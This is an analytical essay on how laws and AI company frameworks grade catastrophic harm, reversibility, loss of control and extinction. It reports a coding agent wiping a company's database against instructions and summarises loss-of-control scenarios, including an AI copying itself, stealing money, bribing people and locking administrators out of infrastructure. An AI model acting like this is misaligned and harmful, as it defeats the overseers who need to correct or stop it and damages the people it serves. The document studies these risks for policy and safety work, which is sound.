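The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If these phrases mean at least 2,000 people and at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times the states' for casualties and 200 times theirs for economic damage. A disaster that killed 500 people would exceed the threshold in California's SB 53 but not OpenAI's, so a framework that assessed only severe harm would miss some of the harms SB 53 covers.

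OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could open unprecedented routes and also needs safeguards during development. Both levels refer to the same severe harm, so Critical doesn't mean that a model could kill more people, although a new route to harm may well lead to a larger disaster. The 2023 version explicitly included existential risk in the catastrophic risks it covered, alongside economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

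Under the 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Permanence can therefore help bring a risk under the policy, but it doesn't raise the risk to a higher level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to grading harm above its first threshold. The original 2023 version gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. Version 3, from 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

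- CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon.
- CB-2 covers models that could significantly help expert teams with moderate resources to create novel weapons, with potential damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

Countries have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, and estimates of the full toll are higher. CB-2 therefore concerns harm more than 100,000 times as large as California's threshold of 50 people. But it applies only to chemical and biological weapons and has no upper limit. It also depends on both the size of the harm and whether the weapon is novel, so help with a known pathogen that could kill as many people would fall under CB-1.

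The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels. One applies to a model that could give people with low or medium resources enough help with a CBRN weapon to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The framework doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths. Assessing expected harm would in principle give a larger disaster more weight, but outsiders can't check where Google DeepMind sets the threshold.

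AI companies mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do because that is easier to test than the harm it might cause. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) reviewed company frameworks from 2023 and 2024. They concluded that capability thresholds account for impact and avoid uncertain estimates of likelihood, but leave the company's risk tolerance implicit.

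### The thresholds compared

The table leaves out property and rights where the text gives no amount.

| Threshold | People harmed | Money | Single incident required? | Mention of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death or serious harm to one person's health | No amount | Applies to an incident or malfunction | Infrastructure only |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No number | No amount | No | In the Code of Practice, as a contributing feature |
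| California, New York and Illinois, catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | None |
| Same three laws, loss of control | One death or bodily injury | None | Applies to an incident | None |
| OpenAI, severe harm (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | A possible condition for tracking a risk |
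| Anthropic, CB-1 | No number | No amount | No | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | No number, but far beyond COVID-19 | No amount | No | None |
| Google DeepMind, severe scale (2025) | No number | No amount | No | None |

Even the numerical financial thresholds aren't equivalent. The states count property damage, while OpenAI counts economic damage, which could include lost output. Dividing OpenAI's financial threshold by its casualty threshold also gives about $100 million per person, five times the states' figure, so a financial disaster has to be larger relative to the casualty threshold to qualify under its policy.

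Fixed numbers make a threshold easy to apply but can exclude serious harm of another kind. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users without reaching 50 casualties or $1 billion. They prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which sets numerical thresholds on several dimensions, including the share of customers affected, how long the disruption lasts and how many EU countries it reaches.

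### Do safeguards against 50 deaths also prevent millions?

Someone who favours a single low threshold can argue that the same safeguards also prevent larger disasters. A filter that blocks a model's instructions for growing a pathogen works regardless of how many people the pathogen could kill. A developer that can shut down a model after it steals from one bank can do so before it attacks a hundred. If disasters usually start as smaller incidents, a low threshold will require developers to act on many of them before the harm grows.

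A low threshold is also easier to enforce, because a regulator only has to show that a model could plausibly harm 51 people. Estimating the chance that it could kill 51 million would be much harder, and a developer could dispute the estimate for years.

But a safeguard usually reduces a danger without removing it, so the same safeguard leaves more expected deaths when the possible disaster is larger. If it cuts the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000 a year, an attack that would kill 60 people has an expected toll of 0.006 deaths a year, and one that would kill 6 million has an expected toll of 600, though both are above the states' threshold.

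A larger disaster may also need a different kind of safeguard. A filter that stops an amateur may only delay a team of experts. A developer can withdraw a dangerous model that it runs on its own computers, but Raman and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively withdraw a model whose weights are already public. Withdrawal also comes too late if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. For process plants, the draft of IEC 61508 required a second means of protection against the largest accidents, but AI laws have no similar requirement.

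The argument for a low threshold is therefore good for deciding who must file reports and publish a framework, but much weaker for deciding how strong the safeguards should be. A single threshold could set the safeguards only if everyone above it had to guard against the worst outcome their model could cause, which would be very expensive for a model that could harm 60 people but not 6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoid this problem by requiring more protection at higher capability levels, which works to the extent that more capable models could also cause larger disasters.

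### A margin below the intolerable

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman and colleagues wrote their recommendations to help companies and governments set these thresholds. They recommend setting them at a "substantial" increase in risk, below the "severe" level, to leave a margin of safety.

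They want a margin mainly because testers may miss some of what a model can do, and because almost all safeguards were unreliable when they wrote. Users could get around the safeguards or remove them with further training. A developer might, for example, set the threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. For CBRN weapons, they propose acting once a model is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. For self-copying, they want the threshold set several levels before a model can do it.

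They use "substantial" to mean more than detectable. If any measurable increase counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason to avoid sensitive tests. Small increases should instead lead to more testing, as should results too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Raman and colleagues also recommend a graded scale of harm. Their example runs from 10 to 10 million deaths, and its first two classes are 0–10 and 11–100. If the classes continued in tenfold steps, there would be seven, and attacks that killed 60 people and 6 million people would be five classes apart. The scale would need to extend further to cover the largest outcomes, since the world population is about 800 times its upper limit.

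The margin allows for errors in measuring a model's abilities, so that a developer acts before the danger is severe. The graded scale distinguishes between 60 deaths and 6 million, which the margin doesn't do, however low the threshold is.

Raman and colleagues also call intolerable risks absolute, meaning that no benefit could justify them. But they accept that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management, not an immediate halt. A graded scale may be unnecessary where a developer must stop however large the disaster could be, but a developer that continues needs an estimate of how many people the model could harm to decide how much protection to add.

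They don't want companies to set these limits alone, partly because societies differ in the losses they can absorb. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A fixed $1 billion threshold can't account for that difference, which matters because a model released in California may cause harm elsewhere.

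## How can irreversible harm be graded when few or none have died?

Assessors can grade irreversible harm without counting deaths if they rate three things separately: how much people lose, how long the loss lasts, and whether anyone can undo it. A single severity number combines all three and usually reflects how much people lose. If a developer lost the ability to shut down an AI system that had not yet hurt anyone, a death count would put the severity at zero, even if the developer could never regain control.

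Harm is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state or the ability to return to it. The examples below show how the three properties can differ.

| Event | How much people lose | How long it lasts | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blackout across a large country | A great deal | A week | Yes |
| Polluted groundwater under a small town | A moderate amount | 50 years, if nobody pays to clean it | Yes, at a cost |
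| Destruction of the only copy of a town's archive | Little | Forever | No |
| An AI system that nobody can shut down | Nothing so far | Unknown | Perhaps not |

The pollution lasts far longer than the blackout, but the town could end it sooner if it found the money, while the archive could not be recovered at any cost.

### Injuries that heal and injuries that don't

Machinery engineers already use reversibility to rank injuries. IEC 62061, a standard for the control systems that keep machines such as presses and robots safe, has four severity classes. Engineers usually quote them as follows.

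| Class | Injury | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Death, or loss of an eye or an arm | No |
| 3 | Broken limb, or loss of a finger | No |
| 2 | Injury that needs a medical practitioner | Yes |
| 1 | Injury that needs first aid | Yes |

The severity classes affect the machine's design. Engineers add the scores for exposure, probability and the chance of avoiding the harm, then look up the total against the severity class to find the required safety integrity level (SIL). For a total of 11 to 13, class 4 requires SIL 3, class 3 requires SIL 2 and class 2 requires SIL 1. A manufacturer therefore has to meet a stricter level when an injury is irreversible.

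Combining permanence and size in one number produces some odd results. A broken leg is in class 3 although it usually heals. A burn that takes a year of treatment but leaves no lasting damage would be in class 2, below the loss of a finger. Class 4 also has the same ceiling as S3 in the car standard.

IEC 62061 builds reversibility into its severity scale, but its classes describe injuries to one person, so they can't grade damage to a power grid or a government. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E goes a little further by putting irreversible damage to the environment in its top category.

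### Why a permanent loss costs more than its size

A permanent loss takes away later choices as well as what people lose at the time. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about the environment in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Engineers who leave a valley alone can still flood it for a reservoir later, but if they flood it now, nobody can turn it into a nature reserve after learning that it would have been worth more as one.

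Gomez and colleagues base part of their proposal for international AI incident response on work by Arrow and Fisher. As Gomez and colleagues explain it, Arrow and Fisher reduced the expected benefit of an irreversible act by its quasi-option value, the value of staying free to act differently once better information arrives.

Suppose a government can let an AI system run its power grid. The handover is permanent, because the government would dismiss its operators and scrap the manual controls. It saves the government $10 billion in the first period. In the second period, the government gains $60 billion if the system is reliable and loses $40 billion if it isn't, with equal probability. Between the two periods, researchers finish a test that shows whether the system is reliable.

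| Choice | First period | Second period, reliable | Second period, unreliable | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 10 | 60 | −40 | 20 |
| Wait, then hand over whatever the test shows | 0 | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Wait, then follow the test | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Waiting for the test is worth $30 billion, compared with $20 billion for handing over the grid now. By waiting, the government gives up $10 billion in the first period but avoids an even chance of losing $40 billion in the second, which is worth $20 billion. That $20 billion is the quasi-option value, the difference between the last two rows. A planner who forgot about the test would compare only the first two rows and hand over the grid now, because $20 billion is more than $10 billion. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages, as this one would, favour irreversible acts too much.

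Now suppose the government keeps its operators and can take the grid back for free before the second period. Handing over the grid immediately would then be worth 10 + ½ × 60, or $40 billion, which is more than waiting would be worth. The system, its faults and the possible $40 billion loss are the same as before, so the increase from $20 billion to $40 billion comes entirely from being able to reverse the decision.

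Reversibility is also a matter of degree. If taking back the grid costs c billion dollars, handing it over now is worth 40 − c/2 billion, as long as c is below 40. Waiting is better if c exceeds 20. If c is 40 or more, taking back the grid costs at least as much as living with the faulty system, so the government gains nothing from being able to take it back.

The result depends on the chance, q, that the test is conclusive. Waiting is worth 10 + 20q, which is more than 20 only when q is above one half. If the government could learn about the system only by using it, the sensible course would be to run a small trial that it could stop, rather than wait.

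The planner also risks counting the same loss twice. The $40 billion already includes everything the grid's failure would cost, and the comparison of choices already accounts for permanence, so the planner shouldn't add a further penalty for it. But a severity scale that counts deaths or dollars at the time of an incident leaves out the later losses and the lost choices, so it needs a separate rating for permanence.

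### Apollo Research's three grades of lost control

Two widely used definitions of loss of control differ on permanence. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An AI agent that ignores an instruction but is easy to switch off could meet the first definition but not the second.

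Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes three grades to cover this range. Apollo tests AI systems for deception and related behaviour.

- Deviation covers limited harm that is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

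In their full report, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) derive the grades from published scenarios. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate and plotted them on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system and by stopping any processes it has started.

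The lower boundary comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. It counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if the attack cost at least $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They could have chosen a lower boundary, since the same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and some other hazards.

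Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On the scale, a cost of $1 is at 0 and a cost of $550 trillion is at 100. The national threshold is at 62. The table lists five of the scenarios, with positions calculated from the formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Position on both axes | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself, steals money and bribes people to approve its code | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
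| A security system locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Shutting down a network of automated companies causes decades of economic disruption | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| AI systems kill everyone | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that writers on loss of control mostly mean events above the national threshold. They place recent failures below that threshold, including one in which a coding agent wiped a company's database against instructions.

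The estimates are rough, but they are probably accurate enough to place an event within about a factor of ten, which is sufficient for a logarithmic graph. The estimate for the infrastructure scenario scales up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole United States, giving a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The estimate for biological weapons is based on the cost of COVID-19.

The larger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios said little about how hard the harm would be to stop. They argue that longer disasters usually cost more, citing research on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. That may be true on average, but using one number for both scores puts all 12 scenarios on one diagonal line. A low-cost but permanent harm, such as losing control of a system that has done little damage so far, should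 have low severity and high persistence, but the method can't produce that combination.

Even if persistence were estimated separately, it wouldn't measure whether anyone can repair the damage. Stix and colleagues compare stopping an event to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. A coding agent that deletes a database is easy to stop, but the data may be gone if nobody kept a backup. An analyst could therefore grade an event as a Deviation even though part of the harm was irreversible.

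The Bounded grade is also very wide. It runs from $1.4 billion to $550 trillion, a factor of nearly 400,000, and Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide it. For now, the grades are most useful as a vocabulary. A legislator who writes "loss of control" into a law can use them to specify whether the phrase refers to a misbehaving shopping agent or the end of human control over the future.

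### Four layers of recovery

Gomez and colleagues ask more directly whether people can recover. They divide recovery into four layers, each of which depends on the one before.

| Layer | Question | When an assessor can usually tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Containment | Can anyone stop the process that causes the harm? | Within hours |
| 2. Control | Can those responsible direct, modify or shut down the system again? | Days to weeks |
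| 3. Technical state | Can they restore the model, its training data and the systems around it? | Weeks to months |
| 4. Society | Can people restore institutions, markets and public trust? | Perhaps not for years |

At each layer, the assessor estimates D, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (all of it can be reversed) to 1 (none of it can). Separate estimates show where recovery fails. For example, a company might contain an AI system by cutting its network connection (D = 0 at the first layer) but never regain the ability to direct it (D = 1 at the second).

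Gomez and colleagues apply the test to Pravda, a Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites. They report that it was planted to feed disinformation into AI training data. It is part of a wider operation that they say publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated Pravda's claims 33% of the time.

Companies can block individual sites, but the operators can create new ones, so containment is partial. Full control isn't possible because no one runs all the affected training pipelines. Restoring the models would mean retraining many of them across the industry, which would cost so much that the damage is irreversible in practice. At the fourth layer, public trust is still declining, with no clear way to restore it. The case has no death toll, so counting deaths would not measure any of this harm.

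For harm that nobody can fully reverse at a reasonable cost, Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a "target state" at which an incident counts as repaired, and measuring D from what remains. Environmental regulators set this kind of target when they clean a polluted site well enough for a factory but not a playground.

The four layers are a better basis for grading than the Playbook's persistence axis, because they distinguish stopping the harm from repairing it. But the rule that D is automatically 1 at the third and fourth layers if control can't be restored seems too strict. Suppose a developer permanently loses access to a warehouse robot whose battery has run out. The robot is contained, and the warehouse can replace it and carry on as before. The rule would still treat the damage to society as completely irreversible.

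Duration also disappears from the overall formula. Gomez and colleagues write the total impairment as:

I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

C is the cost per affected person or organization, N is the number affected, and Cᵣ is the cost of restoring a working state. If a blackout lasts a year and engineers then repair everything, D is 0. On a plain reading, the formula includes the repair bill but none of the losses people suffered during the year. Gomez and colleagues offer it as background for regulators and don't use it to decide which incidents to escalate. Anyone who adopts it as a severity score should add a term for the time before recovery.

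### Outcomes that a death count scores at zero

Outcomes are hardest to grade when people survive but lose the ability to decide their own future. Stix and colleagues quote the philosopher Leonard Dung, who defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently "unable to determine its own future". People in such a world might be healthy and well fed, so the death count or estimated economic damage could be close to zero.

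The Playbook doesn't answer this question. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain, but two of their four Strict scenarios come from arguments about it, by Dung and another philosopher, Joseph Carlsmith. They priced both scenarios at $543.5 trillion, the cost of extinction, because both philosophers name extinction as a likely or prominent form of disempowerment. They didn't price a version in which everyone survives, so it can't be placed on the graph.

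Authoritarian lock-in, the lasting dictatorship classed as catastrophic in the Delphi survey, raises the same difficulty. Dictatorships have so far ended because rulers died, armies changed sides or citizens revolted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI could remove these limits by preserving a regime's goals exactly and enforcing them without relying on people who might defect. If that is right, two dictatorships that look alike in their first year could last for very different lengths of time.

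Slow harm is also hard to grade because it may never include a single event that deserves a high rating. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is a sudden, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

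Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, which governments answer with more surveillance. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

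The scenario shows how such a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also allows for societies partly recovering between shocks, and draws the path as a zigzag. Still, if the mechanism is possible at all, it is a problem for severity scales, because an analyst who rated each disruption when it happened would class it as low or moderate. The final trigger might also look modest before the collapse.

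*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how irreversible harm could occur without any collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them do so. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed an instruction, so there may be no incident to report.

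Incident rules can catch some accumulation by grouping related events. Gomez and colleagues would assess incidents together if they share a cause and fall within a set period:

- about 30 days for a shared technical fault
- about 60 days for similar uses or groups of users
- about 90 days for the same behaviour in different models

These periods suit a spreading software fault but are far too short for a decline over decades. For lasting conditions, Gomez and colleagues suggest instead measuring how common a harm normally is and reporting any spike or sustained rise. Their example is OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That harm had no single starting event for an incident report to describe.

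The grade depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose regulators track the share of important government decisions that a human official could still overturn, and it falls by 3% a year. If they compare each year only with the one before, they will see the same small drop every time, even though the share falls to 54% of its original level after 20 years and 22% after 50. Comparing each year with the first would show the loss of control while officials could still reverse it. Choosing what to measure is harder, because an official may have the legal power to overturn a decision but lack the knowledge to do so.

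### Rating recovery time instead of permanence

One objection to grading reversibility is that every death is irreversible. If an assessor asks only whether any of the harm is permanent, the answer is yes for both a single fatal accident and a permanent world dictatorship. Gomez and colleagues use this question in their escalation framework, and rely on a second question, whether the permanent damage has consequences in other countries, to separate the two cases.

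The objection is much weaker if the assessor first specifies what would have to recover. Nobody can bring back the dead, but a town can recover from a fatal accident, and countries have rebuilt their institutions after wars that killed millions. Deaths belong in the rating for how much people lose, and reversibility can then describe whether the society, or its ability to govern itself, can recover.

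A more serious objection is that people rarely know in advance whether a harm is permanent. The Nazi leadership predicted that its empire would last a thousand years, but it lasted 12. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control may happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred, let alone whether it will last. Regulators could also disagree about which repairs are feasible, since that depends partly on a country's wealth.

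Gomez and colleagues respond by having the assessor assign the highest value of D that fits the evidence when an incident is first reported, then lower it as more becomes known. This follows from the option-value argument, because an incident that officials dismiss too early may become impossible to reverse before they look again. But little evidence is available in the first hours, so many incidents would start at or near D = 1, and a rating that most incidents share doesn't help anyone decide which to handle first.

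A better way to grade irreversible harm is to estimate how long recovery would take. The EU's DORA rules already require financial firms to set and test recovery time objectives for their critical computer systems. The method can also compare harms that might last for centuries without declaring them permanent. For example, if a dictatorship has the same chance of ending every year, dividing one by that chance gives the expected number of years until it ends.

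| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

An expert can estimate that AI-powered surveillance would cut a regime's yearly chance of falling from 5% to 0.1%, and others can dispute that figure. If the regime harms as many people each year in both cases, the expected harm is 50 times as large with the surveillance, because the regime would last 50 times as long on average.

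An assessor could give the chance of recovery within one year, ten years and 100 years, because an average or median recovery time can describe the danger poorly. If a harm has a 90% chance of ending within two years and a 10% chance of never ending, its average duration is infinite and its median is at most two years. The chance of recovery might be 60% within one year and 90% within either ten or 100 years, and the remaining 10% is the chance that the loss is permanent.

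The evidence for such estimates is better at some layers than at others. A bank can rehearse a computer failure, and a utility can measure how long its staff need to run a grid by hand. But nobody can rehearse the recovery of a democracy, and there are few close historical comparisons for a state in which AI systems do the work of the police and the army. The figures for these cases will mostly be expert judgment, so the range of answers is worth publishing along with the average.

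Recovery time should also cover damage from the response. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the stronger measures for containing an escaped AI system would restrict critical infrastructure, which could cause severe or catastrophic harm on top of anything the system had done. Operators might also have to keep networks disabled before restoring power, so that the system stayed contained. If a government cut a region's electricity for a month to stop an AI system that had hurt nobody, the system might be under control within a day, but the region wouldn't have recovered until its hospitals, water supply and businesses were working again.

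## Is extinction only a larger number of deaths?

Extinction would kill more people than any other disaster, but the main argument for giving it a separate class is that it would also prevent future generations from existing. A scale based only on deaths doesn't count them. Even if the scale went up to 8.2 billion, the whole world population, it would barely distinguish extinction from a war that killed 99% of people. That war would cause about 8.12 billion deaths, only 1% fewer than extinction. With tenfold classes, both would be in the class that starts at 1 billion.

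### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) raised this problem at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%

The second outcome is worse than the first, and the third is worse than the second. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the first war, which is 99 times larger in deaths, but he believed that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

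His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If a billion years were scaled down to a day, 5,000 years would take less than half a second. Humanity could still have that future after the first war, but not after extinction.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the greatest achievements to come in later centuries. McMahan (1986) similarly objected to arguments about nuclear deterrence that ignore the effects of nuclear war on future generations.

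The argument assumes that the survivors recover. One percent of the present population is 82 million people, but if they could never rebuild, the first war would destroy much of the same future as the second. Parfit's reasoning therefore supports a boundary based on whether humanity still has a long future, which may not be the same as whether anyone survives.

### Bostrom's grid

A death count also merges how many people a disaster affects with how badly it affects each of them. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) separates the two in a grid with three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it, while a terminal harm kills them or permanently cripples their lives. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

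Bostrom enlarged the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He renamed intensity "severity", a word safety engineers use more broadly. He also added a column for barely noticeable harms and two rows for harms that last for generations.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
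| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Many generations | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Aging |
| All or almost all later generations | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |

The car standard's classes, S0 to S3, all belong in the top row of this grid.

According to IEET's *A New Typology of Risks*, Bostrom added rows to his grid to distinguish harm to every member of a population from harm to the population itself. The 2002 version would have put aging in the same cell as extinction because both are global and terminal, although with aging, children replace the people who die. A death count also fails to separate the two. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years with or without a catastrophe, so the count for this group over that period would be about 8.2 billion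 either way.

Bostrom's existential cell covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, including losses that kill nobody. A class called "extinction" would therefore be narrower.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies the grid to AI. It calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Because the boundary between the two depends on recovery rather than the number of deaths, a disaster that killed 99% of people would still be catastrophic, not existential, if the survivors rebuilt.

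*Calamity Theory*, a book critical of existential-risk studies, objects in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that the field neglects the large body of research on genocide, and partly blames Bostrom's narrow terms. The grid puts genocide in the most severe column, and Bostrom wrote in 2002 that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable. But the objection has some force against a scale that reduces both axes to one number, because a reader would then see only that genocide ranks below the top.

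### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether most people think the first difference is greater. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked the absence of a catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was greater.

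The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question:

- The control version gave only the three outcomes.
- The zebra version described the death of 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterility version, 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children, but nobody died.
- The reminder version asked participants to consider long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.
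- The utopia version promised a very long future without war, crime or sadness, unless humanity went extinct.

The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking judged the second difference greater. The last column is a group that Schubert and colleagues recruited through effective altruism and existential-risk networks. Everyone in this group named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

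| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit guessed correctly about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken that focus, and in Britain each roughly doubled the share of people who chose the second difference. In the US, the increase for sterility was not quite statistically significant.

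The reminder version is the better test of whether people had overlooked the future, because it didn't say how good that future would be. Half of the British participants and most of the Americans still judged the first difference greater. The utopia version also changed the facts by guaranteeing recovery and an excellent future. Its results show that most people would agree with Parfit about such a future, but not that they expect one. In a separate US sample, 183 people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present.

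People can also consider extinction terrible without making its prevention their first priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median US participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. The median US participant said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Another US sample ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth of eight issues, below healthcare and poverty but above car crashes.

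### People who may never exist

Parfit's utilitarian argument counts people who would never be born as a loss. Many philosophers reject this, because nobody exists to miss those lives. On a strict version of their view, we have reason to act only for the sake of people who already exist or who will exist whatever anyone decides. The difference between Parfit's two wars is then only the 82 million extra deaths, which is far smaller than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% of people. Milder versions give possible people some weight, but less than actual ones.

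Parfit's reply concerns choices that affect who is born. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that will cause a catastrophe in 300 years. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, and someone who counts only harm to particular people has no objection to it, although Parfit thought there must be one.

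This is a good reply to the strict view, but it doesn't show that we should judge outcomes by adding up happiness. Parfit pointed out that if more happy lives always make an outcome better, some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided it and also solved the other problems.

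The second group in Parfit's argument can believe that extinction does a special kind of harm without counting the happiness of possible people. Bostrom, for example, quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the human future as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and hopes for grandchildren.

### If extinction is likely anyway

How much future extinction would destroy also depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), examines this with a simple model. Each century of human life has value v, and each century carries the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

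v(1 − r)/r

If the chance of extinction each century, r, is 20%, the future has the expected value of four centuries, compared with 999 if r is 0.1%. People who think extinction is very likely must therefore accept that it would destroy less, because humanity probably wouldn't have lasted long anyway.

Thorstad's main target is the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth the present century plus the expected future, or v/r in total. Multiplying the two gives:

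f × r × v/r = f × v

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

If later centuries are better than this one, a programme that cuts this century's risk is worth more, but mainly when risk is low. If value grows as the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut is worth 4.5 centuries like this one when the risk per century is 20%, and about 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

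Thorstad thinks the best reply is that the danger may be temporary. If risk stayed at 20% per century for two centuries and then fell to 0.01%, a 10% cut now would be worth 160 centuries. If the danger lasted 50 centuries, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century, because humanity would probably die out before the risk fell. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or economic growth will reduce risk so far and so soon, and he leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that correcting three common mistakes brings the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates.

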